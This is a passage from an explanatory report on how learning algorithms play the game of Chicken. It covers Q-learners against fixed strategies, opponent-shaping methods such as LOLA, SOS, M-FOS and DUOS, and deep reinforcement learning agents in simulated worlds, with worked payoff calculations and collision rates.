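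Two populations can also fail to split if their members judge by very little evidence. Suppose that drivers occasionally try each action twice against random opponents from the other side, then adopt whichever gave the better average. A driver on the firm side who crashes once in two trials averages only 5 from standing firm and switches to yielding. A driver on the yielding side who meets one yielder in two trials of standing firm also averages 5, which beats the 0 from yielding twice to firm opponents, and switches to standing firm. Each kind of switch makes the other more likely, until the split collapses. Both populations then stand firm about 42% of the time, 18% of meetings end in a collision, and everyone averages about 14.5. With three trials of each action, the split is also stable, and the outcome depends on where the populations start.

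### Cooperation by accident

The naive learners above compare the expected payoffs of two actions. In a model that Macy and Flache published in 2002, and that Izquierdo and his co-authors replicated, a learner only compares the payoff it just received with its aspiration, a fixed level that it treats as good enough. It becomes more likely to repeat an action that met its aspiration and less likely to repeat one that fell short, and a larger gap between payoff and aspiration produces a larger change. It ignores the opponent's choices and payoffs.

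Suppose Anna and Ben each have an aspiration of 15 on the standard table. When both yield, each gets 30 and becomes more inclined to yield. When only one yields, that driver gets 0 and becomes less inclined to yield, while the other gets 40 and becomes more inclined to stand firm. When they collide, both become much less inclined to stand firm. These changes cancel out on average when each stands firm about 43% of the time. Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium because the average change moves the pair back towards it whenever they stray.

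The pair can still escape by luck. At the balance point, both drivers yield in about 33% of rounds. If they adjust quickly (a learning rate of 0.5 in the model), one round of mutual yielding raises the chance of another to 41%, and two in a row raise it to 49%. Sooner or later, a run of mutual yielding lasts long enough to become a habit that neither driver has any reason to drop. Macy and Flache named this random walk into cooperation stochastic collusion. It happens without promises or threats, and without either driver knowing that the other exists.

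The process depends heavily on the drivers' aspirations. If these lie between 0 and 30, only mutual yielding satisfies both drivers. If they are below 0, a one-sided outcome also satisfies both, and the pair may settle into a pattern where Anna always wins. If they are above 30, no outcome satisfies both, and the drivers never settle.

Learning speed has a different effect here than it had in the race between Anna and Ben. Izquierdo and colleagues found that fast learners reach their long-run behaviour quickly, whereas slow ones go through two distinct phases first. Two slow learners can linger around the self-correcting equilibrium because one lucky round barely changes either driver's behaviour, so they have more collisions. The researchers also found that occasional random mistakes can change the dynamics dramatically. This is a serious qualification for Chicken, because a driver who accidentally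 stands firm against a habitual yielder gets 40, which reinforces standing firm.

### Q-learning, Bully and Godfather

In 2001, Littman and Stone, in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested what happens when one player learns and the other tries to exploit its learning. They had in mind radio spectrum auctions, where the law forbids bidders to negotiate openly but a bidder can punish a rival by bidding up the price of a licence the rival wants.

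Their learners used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each action in each situation. Every round has four steps:

1. Choose the action with the highest value, except that one time in ten, choose at random in order to explore.
2. Receive a payoff.
3. Form a new estimate for that action: the payoff plus 0.9 times the best value available in the next round.
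4. Move the old value a tenth of the way towards the new estimate.

In one version of Chicken, each player received 3 when both yielded and 1 when they collided. When only one yielded, that player received 1.5 and the other received 3.5. A learner that always gets 3 from yielding values that action at 30, because each later payoff counts for a tenth less than the one before. If the opponent then stands firm, the new estimate is 28.5, which is 1.5 for this round plus 27 (nine-tenths of 30) for later rounds. The learner moves its stored value only a tenth of the way to the new estimate, from 30 to 29.85. It therefore takes many such rounds to change which action has the higher value.

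One learner, Q0, had no memory of earlier rounds beyond these values. The other, Q1, also remembered its own last move, so it could value yielding differently depending on whether it had just yielded or stood firm.

Littman and Stone tested both against two fixed strategies that they called leaders. Bully always plays the action that gives it the best result, assuming the opponent makes its best reply. In Chicken, that means always standing firm. Godfather picks a pair of actions, one for each player, that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone. It plays its own action from the pair if the opponent played the other in the previous round, and otherwise punishes the opponent. In Chicken, this means Godfather copies the opponent's previous move.

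Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the scores are averages over the last 5,000 rounds of 100 matches:

| | Q0 | Q1 | Bully | Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Q0 | 2.452 | 2.535 | 3.375 | 2.849 |
| Against Q1 | 2.391 | 2.868 | 3.374 | 2.948 |

The scores belong to the strategies named at the top of the columns, as can be checked with Bully. A learner that has given in to Bully still moves at random in 10% of rounds and stands firm in half of those, so it yields 95% of the time. Bully then gets 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, exactly the score in the table. The learner would get only 1.475.

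Bully wins because it never changes its strategy. Q-learning assumes a fixed opponent, which is correct against Bully, so it learns the best reply, which is to give in. When two Q0 learners play each other, each faces an opponent that is also learning. They average about 2.5, with a large spread between matches because which learner gets stuck as the winner varies from match to match.

Two Q1 learners did surprisingly well, scoring 2.868 with hardly any spread. They mostly yield to each other, but every few dozen rounds one tries standing firm, profits until the other adapts, then relearns that yielding was better and goes back to it.

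Littman and Stone didn't run Bully against itself, and didn't need to. Two Bullies collide every round and get 1 each. Two Godfathers would yield to each other and get 3. Filling in these numbers for a player who has to choose between being Q1 and being Bully gives this table of the player's own payoffs:

| | Opponent is Q1 | Opponent is Bully |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Q1** | 2.87 | 1.475 |
| **Play Bully** | 3.37 | 1 |

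The four payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, with learning replacing yielding. Bully is the better choice when fewer than about half of the opponents are also Bullies. Littman and Stone therefore described two clever players as facing "a kind of meta-game of chicken", in which each tries to put off learning for as long as possible. They added that a learner may gain by convincing a would-be leader that the learner is too dim to recognise the effects of its own actions, because threatening such an opponent is pointless.

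Godfather's results show that a threat works only on a learner that can connect the punishment with the move that provoked it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather got 2.947 against Q1, close to the full payoff for cooperation, but only 1.383 against Q0, which can't make that connection. Bully got about 1.2 against either learner, so constant firmness, which works in Chicken, doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma.

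A collision in these simulations scored 1, only slightly worse than the 1.5 for yielding, which makes Bully look better than it would if crashes were more severe. Against a learner that yields 95% of the time on the standard table, Bully would average 36.5 and Godfather about 29. If a crash scored -300 instead of -30, Bully's average would drop to 23 and Godfather's only to 28, because Bully crashes every time the learner explores by standing firm, and Godfather rarely does.

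### What learners with more memory do

Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, let Q-learners remember what both players did in the previous round. They varied the payoffs of Chicken with a single number d: 2 each for mutual yielding, 2 + d for standing firm against a yielder, d for the yielder, and 0 for a collision. Each pair played 200,000 rounds, and Kimbrough and Lu counted the outcomes in the last 100 rounds of 100 such runs. For one of their two exploration methods, the results were:

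| d | Both yield | One yields | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 11% | 2% |
| 1 | 13% | 86% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 2% | 97% | 1% |

The break-even probability is 1/2 in every row, so the simple gradient rule from the start of this section would move each of these pairs in the same direction from the same starting point. The Q-learners nonetheless switched from mutual yielding to one-sided outcomes at around d = 1, where the players' combined payoff from a one-sided outcome (2 + 2d) overtakes the 4 they get from mutual yielding. Kimbrough and Lu concluded that these learners are good at extracting the total wealth available in a game. They suggested that at low d the learners avoid standing firm because a collision would be too damaging. That can't be the whole explanation, since at low d yielding to a firm opponent also leaves a player with almost nothing. Memory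 probably matters, because it allows one player's firmness to change what the other does next.

Players can also split a high total unequally. In a separate set of 100 runs at d = 1, only 10 pairs took strict turns at winning, and another 13 cycled through both one-sided outcomes and mutual yielding. Another 76 settled on a single outcome. When that outcome was one-sided, one player got 3 every round and the other got 1.

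Learners can also choose among whole rules for playing instead of single moves. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, simulated this in four games. In Chicken, the two most common rules were "Grim-Trigger", which cooperates until the opponent fails to and then never cooperates again, and "Win-Stay, Lose-Shift", which repeats a move that went well and changes one that didn't. Across the four games, pairs that settled quickly tended to settle on cooperation, unlike those that settled very slowly.

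### Learners built to compromise

*Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) introduces M-Qubed, a Q-learner that remembers both players' last moves. Crandall and Goodrich designed it to reach a good compromise without losing heavily to an opponent who refused one. When two copies played Chicken, with payoffs of 3.5, 3, 2 and 1, they learned to yield to each other and earned more than pairs of the other learners tested. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledged that more intelligent agents could still "bully" M-Qubed.

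A later version of M-Qubed, described in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011), combines three tendencies. It usually plays the action with the highest estimated value. It starts every estimate at the highest level the game could possibly pay, so it keeps looking for something better until experience lowers the estimates. It also keeps a running total of how far its payoffs have fallen short of its maximin value, the average it could guarantee itself whatever the opponent did. As this shortfall approaches a fixed tolerance, M-Qubed becomes more likely to switch to its safest strategy. The probability is (shortfall/tolerance)¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at half the tolerance and 35% at nine-tenths. Once the shortfall reaches the tolerance, M-Qubed plays the safest strategy permanently.

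Crandall and Goodrich proved that, in the long run, M-Qubed averages at least its maximin value against any opponent. This guarantee is useful in many games but weak in Chicken, where the safest strategy is to yield every time, so M-Qubed is guaranteed only the payoff for always yielding. If an opponent stood firm from the first round, M-Qubed, with their settings, would yield permanently after at most roughly 600 to 1,200 collisions, and might well do so sooner. The opponent would win every round after that.

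M-Qubed played in tournaments against 16 other learning algorithms, with 300,000 rounds per match. It had the best average score over twelve games, but in Chicken, where the payoffs were 1, 0.84, 0.33 and 0, it came eighth of 17 with 0.763. A much simpler "satisficing" learner came first with an average of 0.920. It repeats any move that meets its aspiration, tries something else when a move doesn't, and gradually adjusts the aspiration towards the payoffs it receives. Mutual yielding pays only 0.84, so this learner must have won outright in at least half of its rounds. A plausible reason is that, although it was designed for compromise, its aspiration fell so slowly that the other learners adapted first.

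Crandall and Goodrich also ran a tournament in which successful algorithms spread through a population and unsuccessful ones died out. After 1,000 generations of Chicken, the satisficing learner made up 64.1% of the population and M-Qubed made up 35.9%. Exp3 and WMA, which had come second and third in the ordinary tournament, had disappeared. Scoring well against weak opponents stops helping once those opponents are gone, and M-Qubed survived because it did well against other successful learners.

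M-Qubed's initial optimism was essential to this. In evolutionary tournaments of randomly generated games with conflicting interests, a version without the optimism made up almost none of the population. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that optimism also helps learners coordinate in Stag Hunt, where the highest payoff comes from mutual cooperation, so optimism draws both players towards the same outcome. In Chicken, two optimists may each hold out for the winner's payoff. M-Qubed overcomes this in self-play because its estimates fall until mutual yielding looks best. Unlike some later algorithms, it cannot predict how its own moves will change what the opponent learns. Crandall went on to test other learners against people.

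## Learners that try to steer their opponent

A naive learner gives way to any opponent that stays firm long enough, which is how Bully won its matches. An opponent-shaping learner tries to exploit this by choosing its own updates partly for their effect on what the opponent learns next. It may therefore accept a loss now to make the opponent more likely to yield later.

Researchers developed learners that steer their opponent in order to bring about cooperation. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm called LOLA and tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. Each player also did better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, so even selfish players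 had a reason to adopt it, but the algorithm is much more dangerous in Chicken.

### The three parts of a LOLA update

Let Anna stand firm with probability x and Ben with probability y, as before. With the standard payoffs, Anna's expected payoff is

V = 30 + 10x − 30y − 40xy

A LOLA learner in Anna's seat updates x in three steps:

1. Forecast Ben's next update, assuming that he is a naive learner. His probability of standing firm would move from y to y + η(10 − 40x). Here η is the look-ahead rate, the learning speed that Anna attributes to Ben.
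2. Work out Anna's expected payoff after that update.
3. Move x in the direction that raises this forecast payoff.

The push on x in the third step is the sum of three terms, which Hutter labels "naive", "anticipate" and "shape":

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Naive | 10 − 40y |
| Anticipate | −40η(10 − 40x) |
| Shape | 40η(30 + 40x) |

A naive learner's update consists only of the naive term. The anticipate term corrects this update for the change Ben is about to make to his strategy. If Anna stands firm more than a quarter of the time, Ben is about to stand firm less often, which makes standing firm more attractive to her, so the term is positive. If she stands firm less than a quarter of the time, he is about to stand firm more often, so the term is negative.

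The shape term measures what Anna gains by changing Ben's update. A small increase in x lowers Ben's next probability by 40η times as much, and Anna gains 30 + 40x for each unit it falls. Both factors are always positive, so in Chicken the shape term pushes Anna towards standing firm whatever the drivers are doing.

With a look-ahead rate of 0.01, the terms come to:

| Anna stands firm | Ben stands firm | Naive | Anticipate | Shape | Total |
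|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | +4 | +20 | +14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +6 | −2.4 | +13.6 | +17.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −30 | −4 | +12 | −22 |
| 1 | 1 | −30 | +12 | +28 | +10 |

In the first row, a LOLA learner becomes more likely to stand firm, whereas a naive learner would become more likely to yield. In the third row, Ben always stands firm and Anna always yields. The total is negative, so Anna keeps yielding even if she is a LOLA learner. The last row is the dangerous one because the drivers crash in every round and both are still pushed towards standing firm.

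LOLA gives Anna an advantage over a naive Ben. Suppose she starts at 0.2 and he starts at 0.3, and both learn at the speed of 0.001 used in the previous section. If both were naive, Ben would win because he started firmer. If Anna instead uses LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.01, she passes the break-even point of 1/4 after four updates. Ben then begins to soften, and she wins.

In a single round of Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, both extra terms are zero. Standing firm gains Ben 10 whatever Anna does, so she cannot influence his update. LOLA can produce cooperation in this game only if each player's move can depend on the other's, through memory or prediction.

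### How SOS limits the shape term

The original LOLA left out the anticipate term. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, put it back and described a failure they called "arrogant" behaviour. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. To move, one has to pedal backwards, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. A LOLA rider pushes forwards harder because it predicts that the other will adapt. When both riders use LOLA, they push against each other and both are worse off.

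Their remedy, SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), keeps the first two terms whole and multiplies the shape term by a number p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. Two rules limit p:

- If the shape term opposes the sum of the first two terms, it may cancel only part of that sum. With the recommended setting, it can cancel at most half.
- As the naive term approaches zero, p falls to zero too, so the shape term cannot push players away from a point where neither has a reason to move.

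In the last row of the table above, the first two terms add up to −18 and the shape term is +28. SOS limits the shape term to +9, so the total is −9 and Anna backs away from the collision.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS learners that start near a stable resting point will settle there if their steps are small enough. This guarantee covers a very broad class of games, but it doesn't determine which driver yields in Chicken, because the game has a stable outcome for each possible winner and the proof applies equally to both.

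### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter tested both algorithms on transparent agents, which can each predict how the other will play against them. An agent's policy consists of four probabilities: how often it consults a prediction of the opponent's move, and how often it yields when it predicts that the opponent will yield, when it predicts that the opponent will stand firm, and when it has no prediction. Because each agent's prediction can depend on the other's, the chain of predictions could go on forever. Hutter therefore required each agent to act without a prediction at least once in 1,000 times, which eventually ends the chain.

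All four probabilities started close to one half. The agents played 1,000 single rounds of Chicken with the standard payoffs and updated after each one. Each agent's score was its expected payoff in one final round. Hutter ran each pairing 100 times.

As in the previous section, two naive agents ended with one always firm and the other always yielding, so the average payoff was 20. LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates did not divide the wins evenly. This table gives the average payoff of the agent named on the left:

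| Look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with a rate of 3 earned 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which earned 9.8. If every run ended in a definite outcome and none in a collision, the first learner won about 72% of the runs and lost 14%, and both learners yielded in the remaining 14%.

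Looking further ahead isn't always better. A learner with a rate of 10 earned nothing against one with a rate of 1. Hutter attributes this to the learner's assumption that its opponent will keep moving in its present direction, which becomes less reliable the further ahead the learner forecasts.

Some agents won by finding a way to commit themselves. In one pairing of SOS learners, the agent with the higher look-ahead rate stopped consulting predictions and always stood firm, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Transparency matters here because it lets the opponent see the commitment, which is a condition from the theory of commitment.

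LOLA did help both players in some settings. When both had the same look-ahead rate, mutual yielding became the most common outcome at some intermediate values of that rate. This never happened with SOS. In a separate experiment, Hutter replaced prediction with ordinary repeated play, in which agents remember the previous round, and mutual yielding became more common across a wide range of rates.

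### When both learners stand firm

The results above come from an exact version of each algorithm, which calculates the payoff after the opponent's predicted update. The original papers used a first-order approximation, which estimates that payoff by extending the present trend in a straight line. With this approximation and large look-ahead rates, LOLA learners paired with each other ended up standing firm, as did SOS learners, and each learner received the worst possible payoff of −30.

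The simplified model of Anna and Ben shows how this happens with LOLA. The anticipate and shape terms both grow in proportion to the look-ahead rate. Once the rate exceeds 0.0375, the total push is positive whatever the two drivers are doing, so both become more likely to drive straight until they collide every time. Each driver forecasts that the other is about to give way. The crashes don't correct this forecast, because LOLA recalculates it from the payoffs at every update without checking whether the previous forecast was right.

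SOS's failure is more surprising, since Letcher and colleagues designed it to prevent arrogance. It fails because the first rule for p only stops the shape term from overruling the sum of the naive and anticipate terms, and that sum can itself be wrong. Suppose both drivers always stand firm and the look-ahead rate is above 0.025. Anna then forecasts that Ben will stand firm less than a quarter of the time after his next update. Against such an opponent she should stand firm, so the naive and anticipate terms add up to a positive number and SOS applies the shape term in full. Ben makes the same forecast about Anna.

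The exact version probably avoids this because its forecasts stay within the range of possible probabilities. Suppose both drivers stand firm half the time and the look-ahead rate is 1. The straight-line formula gives a total push of 2,390. If the calculation stops Ben's probability of standing firm at zero, the push on Anna is only 10, her gain from standing firm against someone who always yields. The smaller push leaves time for small differences between the drivers to grow until one yields, while the larger one makes both stand firm right away.

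Another possible problem was LOLA's assumption that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) removed this assumption in *COLA* by training two neural networks, one per player, to produce consistent updates, meaning that each player's update is the right one given the update the other will actually make. They tested this in a single-round Chicken where each player gets 0 if both yield and −100 if they collide. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. At a high look-ahead rate, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while the COLA learners yielded.

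The comparison algorithms suggest that consistency does not explain this. Exact LOLA also yielded, although it still treats its opponent as naive. So did a version that nests LOLA's forecasts several layers deep, even though its updates at that look-ahead rate were less consistent than ordinary LOLA's. The straight-line approximation therefore seems a likelier cause of ordinary LOLA's failure to yield than the false assumption that the opponent is naive. Willi and colleagues also found that self-consistent learners still behave arrogantly in the tandem game, which they called a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

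### Choosing an algorithm is a game too

An agent's principal, the person or organisation it plays for, has to choose an algorithm before play begins. Hutter treated this choice as a game. In the table of LOLA learners, a look-ahead rate of 3 is the best choice against every rate, or within sampling error of the best. If both principals choose it, each averages 21.2, barely more than the 20 they would have averaged with naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same choice gave each principal 29.8, close to the 30 that mutual cooperation yields. Better algorithms let both principals do well in that game, but in Chicken their agents still competed to be the one that stands firm.

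In the tandem game, by contrast, a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner, although two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners. Each principal should therefore choose LOLA whatever the other does, and both end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The clearest numbers for Chicken come from Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. They ran naive and LOLA learners through 100 updates of repeated Chicken, with the same payoffs of 0, 1, −1 and −100. A principal choosing between the two algorithms faces these average payoffs:

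| | Opponent is naive | Opponent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Submit a naive learner** | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| **Submit a LOLA learner** | 0.94 | −85.96 |

The average score of −85.96 means that about 86% of play ended in collisions. Both players score 0 when both yield, and when only one yields, the winner's 1 cancels the loser's −1 in the pair's average. Only collisions, at −100 for each player, can lower that average. The −85.96 is averaged over many random starting points, so some pairs may have avoided collisions while others crashed almost constantly. In Lu and colleagues' description of the algorithm, this version of LOLA also uses the exact forecast, so an exact forecast alone does not prevent collisions in repeated play.

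The four payoffs in the table have the same order as in Chicken, with submitting LOLA corresponding to standing firm, so delegating to a cleverer learner leaves the principals with almost the same problem. A principal should submit LOLA only if the chance that the other principal does so is below about 1.1%, compared with a threshold of 1% for standing firm in the underlying game.

Foerster and colleagues found that each player gains by switching to LOLA. Here, that is true only for the first principal to switch, who gains 0.94 per round. If the second also switches, both lose heavily.

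### Getting in before LOLA

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues proposed M-FOS, which plans over the whole match. They trained a neural network to play an outer game in which each move is a complete policy for the repeated game. At each step, the network takes both players' current policies as input and outputs its own next policy, and the opponent makes its usual update. A match lasts 100 steps, and ordinary trial-and-error training adjusts the network to raise its total payoff over all of them. M-FOS needs no formula for how its opponent learns, and it can accept losses early in a match to gain more later.

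Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 0.97, slightly more than LOLA did. Against LOLA, it lost badly at first, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because M-FOS had to start from a random policy. After a single update against most random policies, LOLA stands firm with high probability. By the time M-FOS could choose a policy, LOLA was already standing firm, and the best M-FOS could do was yield.

Lu and colleagues then let M-FOS learn its starting policy as well, so it could influence LOLA's first update. The result reversed, with M-FOS scoring 0.5 and LOLA −1.5. These scores add up to −1, and each collision lowers the pair's total by 200, so the players collided in about one round out of 200. In nearly all the others, M-FOS stood firm and LOLA yielded. The reversal is a small working example of a commitment race, because the algorithms and payoffs were the same as before and M-FOS won by acting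 one step earlier.

Another algorithm in the comparison learned only its starting policy and was a naive learner from then on. It scored −0.42 against LOLA's 0.40, while a naive learner with a random start scored −0.97. A good starting policy therefore prevented about half of the loss to LOLA.

Two M-FOS learners averaged −0.01 against each other, with almost no collisions. Lu and colleagues had first trained each against naive learners, then gradually replaced those with other M-FOS learners. Learners that steer their opponents can therefore mostly avoid collisions with each other in Chicken, at least when they have trained against other such learners.

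### DUOS and the tournament of 2026

LOLA, SOS and COLA all need inside information about the opponent, such as its parameters and payoffs. M-FOS uses the opponent's policy in matrix games (games that a payoff table fully describes). *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that removes this requirement. DUOS learns an update rule and applies it using only the agent's own payoffs and the history of its own matches.

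After each match of 20 rounds, a small neural network adjusts the agent's probability of yielding after each possible outcome of the previous round. For each outcome, the network receives data on how often it came up, how often the opponent yielded next and how much the agent earned. Lee and colleagues trained the network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, rewarding it for the agent's payoffs across the whole lifetime. The opponents were mostly naive learners and copies of the agent, along with some players that nearly always made the same move. Later stages of training added opponents built to exploit the way the network adjusts the agent's behavior.

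The best evidence that the resulting rule steers its opponents comes from the prisoner's dilemma. By the end of a lifetime, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. When Lee and colleagues held DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14% of rounds. The naive learner had therefore learned to cooperate because DUOS's policy changed over time.

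Lee and colleagues entered this rule, trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, in a Chicken tournament. Each player got 3 if both yielded and 0 if they collided. If only one yielded, that player got 1 and the other got 4. Each score is the average undiscounted payoff per round over 50 matches. Among the six entrants, DUOS came first with 1.81. A version of LOLA that infers its opponent's policy from observed moves came second with 1.78, a naive learner came fourth with 1.64, and M-FOS came last with 1.60.

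The six entrants averaged 1.69, which is low. Two players who never collide average at least 2.5 each, because a one-sided round pays 4 and 1 and mutual yielding pays more. The entrants therefore collided in between 32% and 44% of rounds. The rate is 32% if every other round was one-sided, since 2.5 × 0.68 is about 1.69, and 44% if every other round was mutual yielding. Two players tossing coins would collide in a quarter of rounds and average 2.0, more than any entrant scored.

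The average hides enormous differences between pairs:

| Pair | Average payoffs | Share of rounds with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and a copy of itself | 2.92 each | at most 3% |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.44 and 2.54 | at most 17% |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.91 and 0.98 | about 2% |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 0.11 and 0.30 | about 92% |
| M-FOS and Shaper | 0.06 and 0.26 | about 94% |

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, a simplified relative of M-FOS that uses a single network with memory. Lee and colleagues suggest that Shaper and M-FOS stood firm because both had trained only against naive learners, which always gave way in the end. Lu and colleagues' M-FOS learners had trained with one another and hardly ever collided. The difference seems to come more from the training opponents than from the algorithm.

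Adding Shaper to the tournament lowered the average score to 1.45, which implies collisions in 42% to 52% of play. It also dropped DUOS to third. The naive learner came second, ahead of M-FOS and Shaper, because it yielded to both of them and scored about 1 per round. M-FOS and Shaper crashed into almost every other agent that wouldn't yield.

DUOS's success against copies of itself needs qualifying, because in those training matches Lee and colleagues gave both copies the average of their two payoffs, which rewarded them for succeeding together. The organisations behind two rival agents would have to agree to such a scheme. In the other training matches, DUOS's reward was only its own payoff.

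They also trained a separate DUOS rule on Chicken itself. It learned to yield to firm opponents, which raised its score from 1.81 to 2.10. But its rank fell from first to third because its opponents gained even more. M-FOS's score, for example, rose from 1.60 to 2.31. An opponent trained to exploit the new rule could also gain far more from it than from the old one. A principal who cares only about its own payoff should prefer the rule that yields, but if many principals used that rule, submitting an agent that never yields would be very profitable.

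### What a payoff table leaves out

The collision rates in these experiments come from a small set of research algorithms, and adding one entrant to Lee and colleagues' tournament raised the minimum rate from 32% to 42%. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed systems would collide, which depends on which agents people use and how often those that rarely yield meet each other.

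Deployed agents may also be harder to steer, because all the algorithms in this section work by influencing an opponent's future updates. An agent whose weights are fixed during use doesn't update this way, though it may still adapt to the history in its prompt. Its developer may later retrain it on records of its encounters, but steering would then take months and depend on the company's decisions, and none of these simulations model either.

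In a matrix game, yielding is a single, clearly labelled move. Khan and colleagues point out that real-world cooperation usually takes a series of actions, and that it is often unclear whether any one of them is cooperative. A driver who slows slightly at a junction might be giving way or just being careful, and the other driver may not notice.

Some evidence suggests that steering gets harder as games become more complex. Lee and colleagues also tried DUOS in Coin Game, where two players move around a small grid collecting coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The resulting rule was almost identical to an ordinary learning algorithm with no steering. They attribute this to the rule's limited form, which could only shrink or reverse ordinary updates in that game. Khan and colleagues did get Shaper to steer naive learners in larger grid worlds, so the difficulty can be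 overcome.

Finally, simulated learners can crash as often as training requires. To reproduce M-FOS for a single matrix game, Lee and colleagues trained it on about four million lifetimes of 100 steps each. Nobody could train a car or a military system that way on real collisions. Developers would have to train such a system in simulation against opponents they chose, and M-FOS and Shaper crashed most against opponents they had not trained with.

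## Deep reinforcement learners in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, standing firm takes a series of movements, so the other player may see the first few in time to respond.

Movement works as a commitment only when it is hard to reverse and the other player is watching. Suppose Anna and Ben walk towards each other along a corridor, one square per turn, starting ten squares apart. If Anna walks straight ahead for three turns, Ben learns very little, because she still has time to step aside. If she is pushing a loaded trolley that takes five turns to stop, he can infer from the same three steps that she can no longer avoid him. Players can also wait to see what the other does, slow down a little, feint, or stay away from each other altogether, and a learner has to discover these options by trial and error.

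### Two learners crossing paths

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one. The agents either faced each other or had paths that crossed at right angles. An agent received a reward only when it reached its target edge. It received a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step before it arrived, which favored shorter routes.

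Both agents used deep Q-learning, which replaces a Q-learner's table of values with a neural network. The network received images showing the agent's own position, the other agent's position and the target edge. Each input covered several recent steps, so the network could detect which way the other agent was moving.

Although the starting positions were symmetric, the agents learned different behaviour. One went straight to its target. The other stepped out of the way first when the two faced each other, and waited for the first agent to pass when their paths crossed at right angles.

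Which agent got the direct route depended on chance. Early in training, one happened to reach its target first and went on to refine its path into a straight line. The other was then learning against an opponent that no longer moved aside. Similarly, two naive learners playing a game defined by a payoff table split into firm and yielding roles after a small chance difference.

Reddi and Vinnicombe were surprised by this at first, since they had expected a symmetric solution in which both agents lost a little time. Their payoffs explain why that solution doesn't last. The direct route has the highest payoff, a detour has a lower one and a collision has the lowest, so once one agent makes a detour, the other does better by going direct. An agent that makes a detour gets the same payoff whether or not the other makes one too, so R equals S, which is a borderline case of Chicken.

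The large penalty for collisions also keeps the break-even probability low, so going round is the better choice even when a crash is fairly unlikely. The paper doesn't report the penalties or the number of training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably the agents split this way.

The two agents also never played with partners from other training runs. Suppose the left-hand agent from one run were paired with the right-hand agent from another. If each side learns the direct route in half of the runs, then in a quarter of these pairs both agents would have learned to go straight. They would probably crash, although each had a perfect record with its original partner.

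### Tokens as commitments

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite that places trained agents among partners they have never encountered. In one of its worlds, "Chicken in the Matrix", eight players move around a map collecting red "hawk" tokens and green "dove" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive rewards that depend on the tokens they carry.

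A player's share of hawk tokens counts as its probability of standing firm. Two pure doves get 3 each, and two pure hawks get 0 each. When a pure hawk meets a pure dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. The break-even probability is therefore 1/2. Suppose Anna has three hawk tokens and one dove token, while Ben has one hawk and three doves. The game gives each player the average score they would get if Anna stood firm 75% of the time and Ben 25%, which is 3.5 for Anna and 2 for Ben.

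Each hawk token commits a player a little further to hawk. Players can't drop tokens, so a player can lower its hawk share only by collecting dove tokens. After four hawk tokens, it needs four dove tokens to return to the break-even point and sixteen to bring its hawk share down to 20%. Another player may hit it with the beam before it has collected them.

This commitment is only partly visible, because players can't see what others are carrying. They see an area of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of them, and have to remember which tokens they saw each player collect. A player that gathers hawk tokens out of sight is like a driver who throws out the steering wheel when nobody is looking. A player can also deceive others by collecting a few dove tokens in full view and then filling up on hawk tokens.

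The 2021 rules favour standing firm more than the payoffs alone do. After a meeting, the game removes the player with the lower payoff for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps and empties its inventory, while the winner keeps its tokens and plays on. A dove that meets a hawk therefore gets a payoff of 2 but loses its tokens and those 200 steps.

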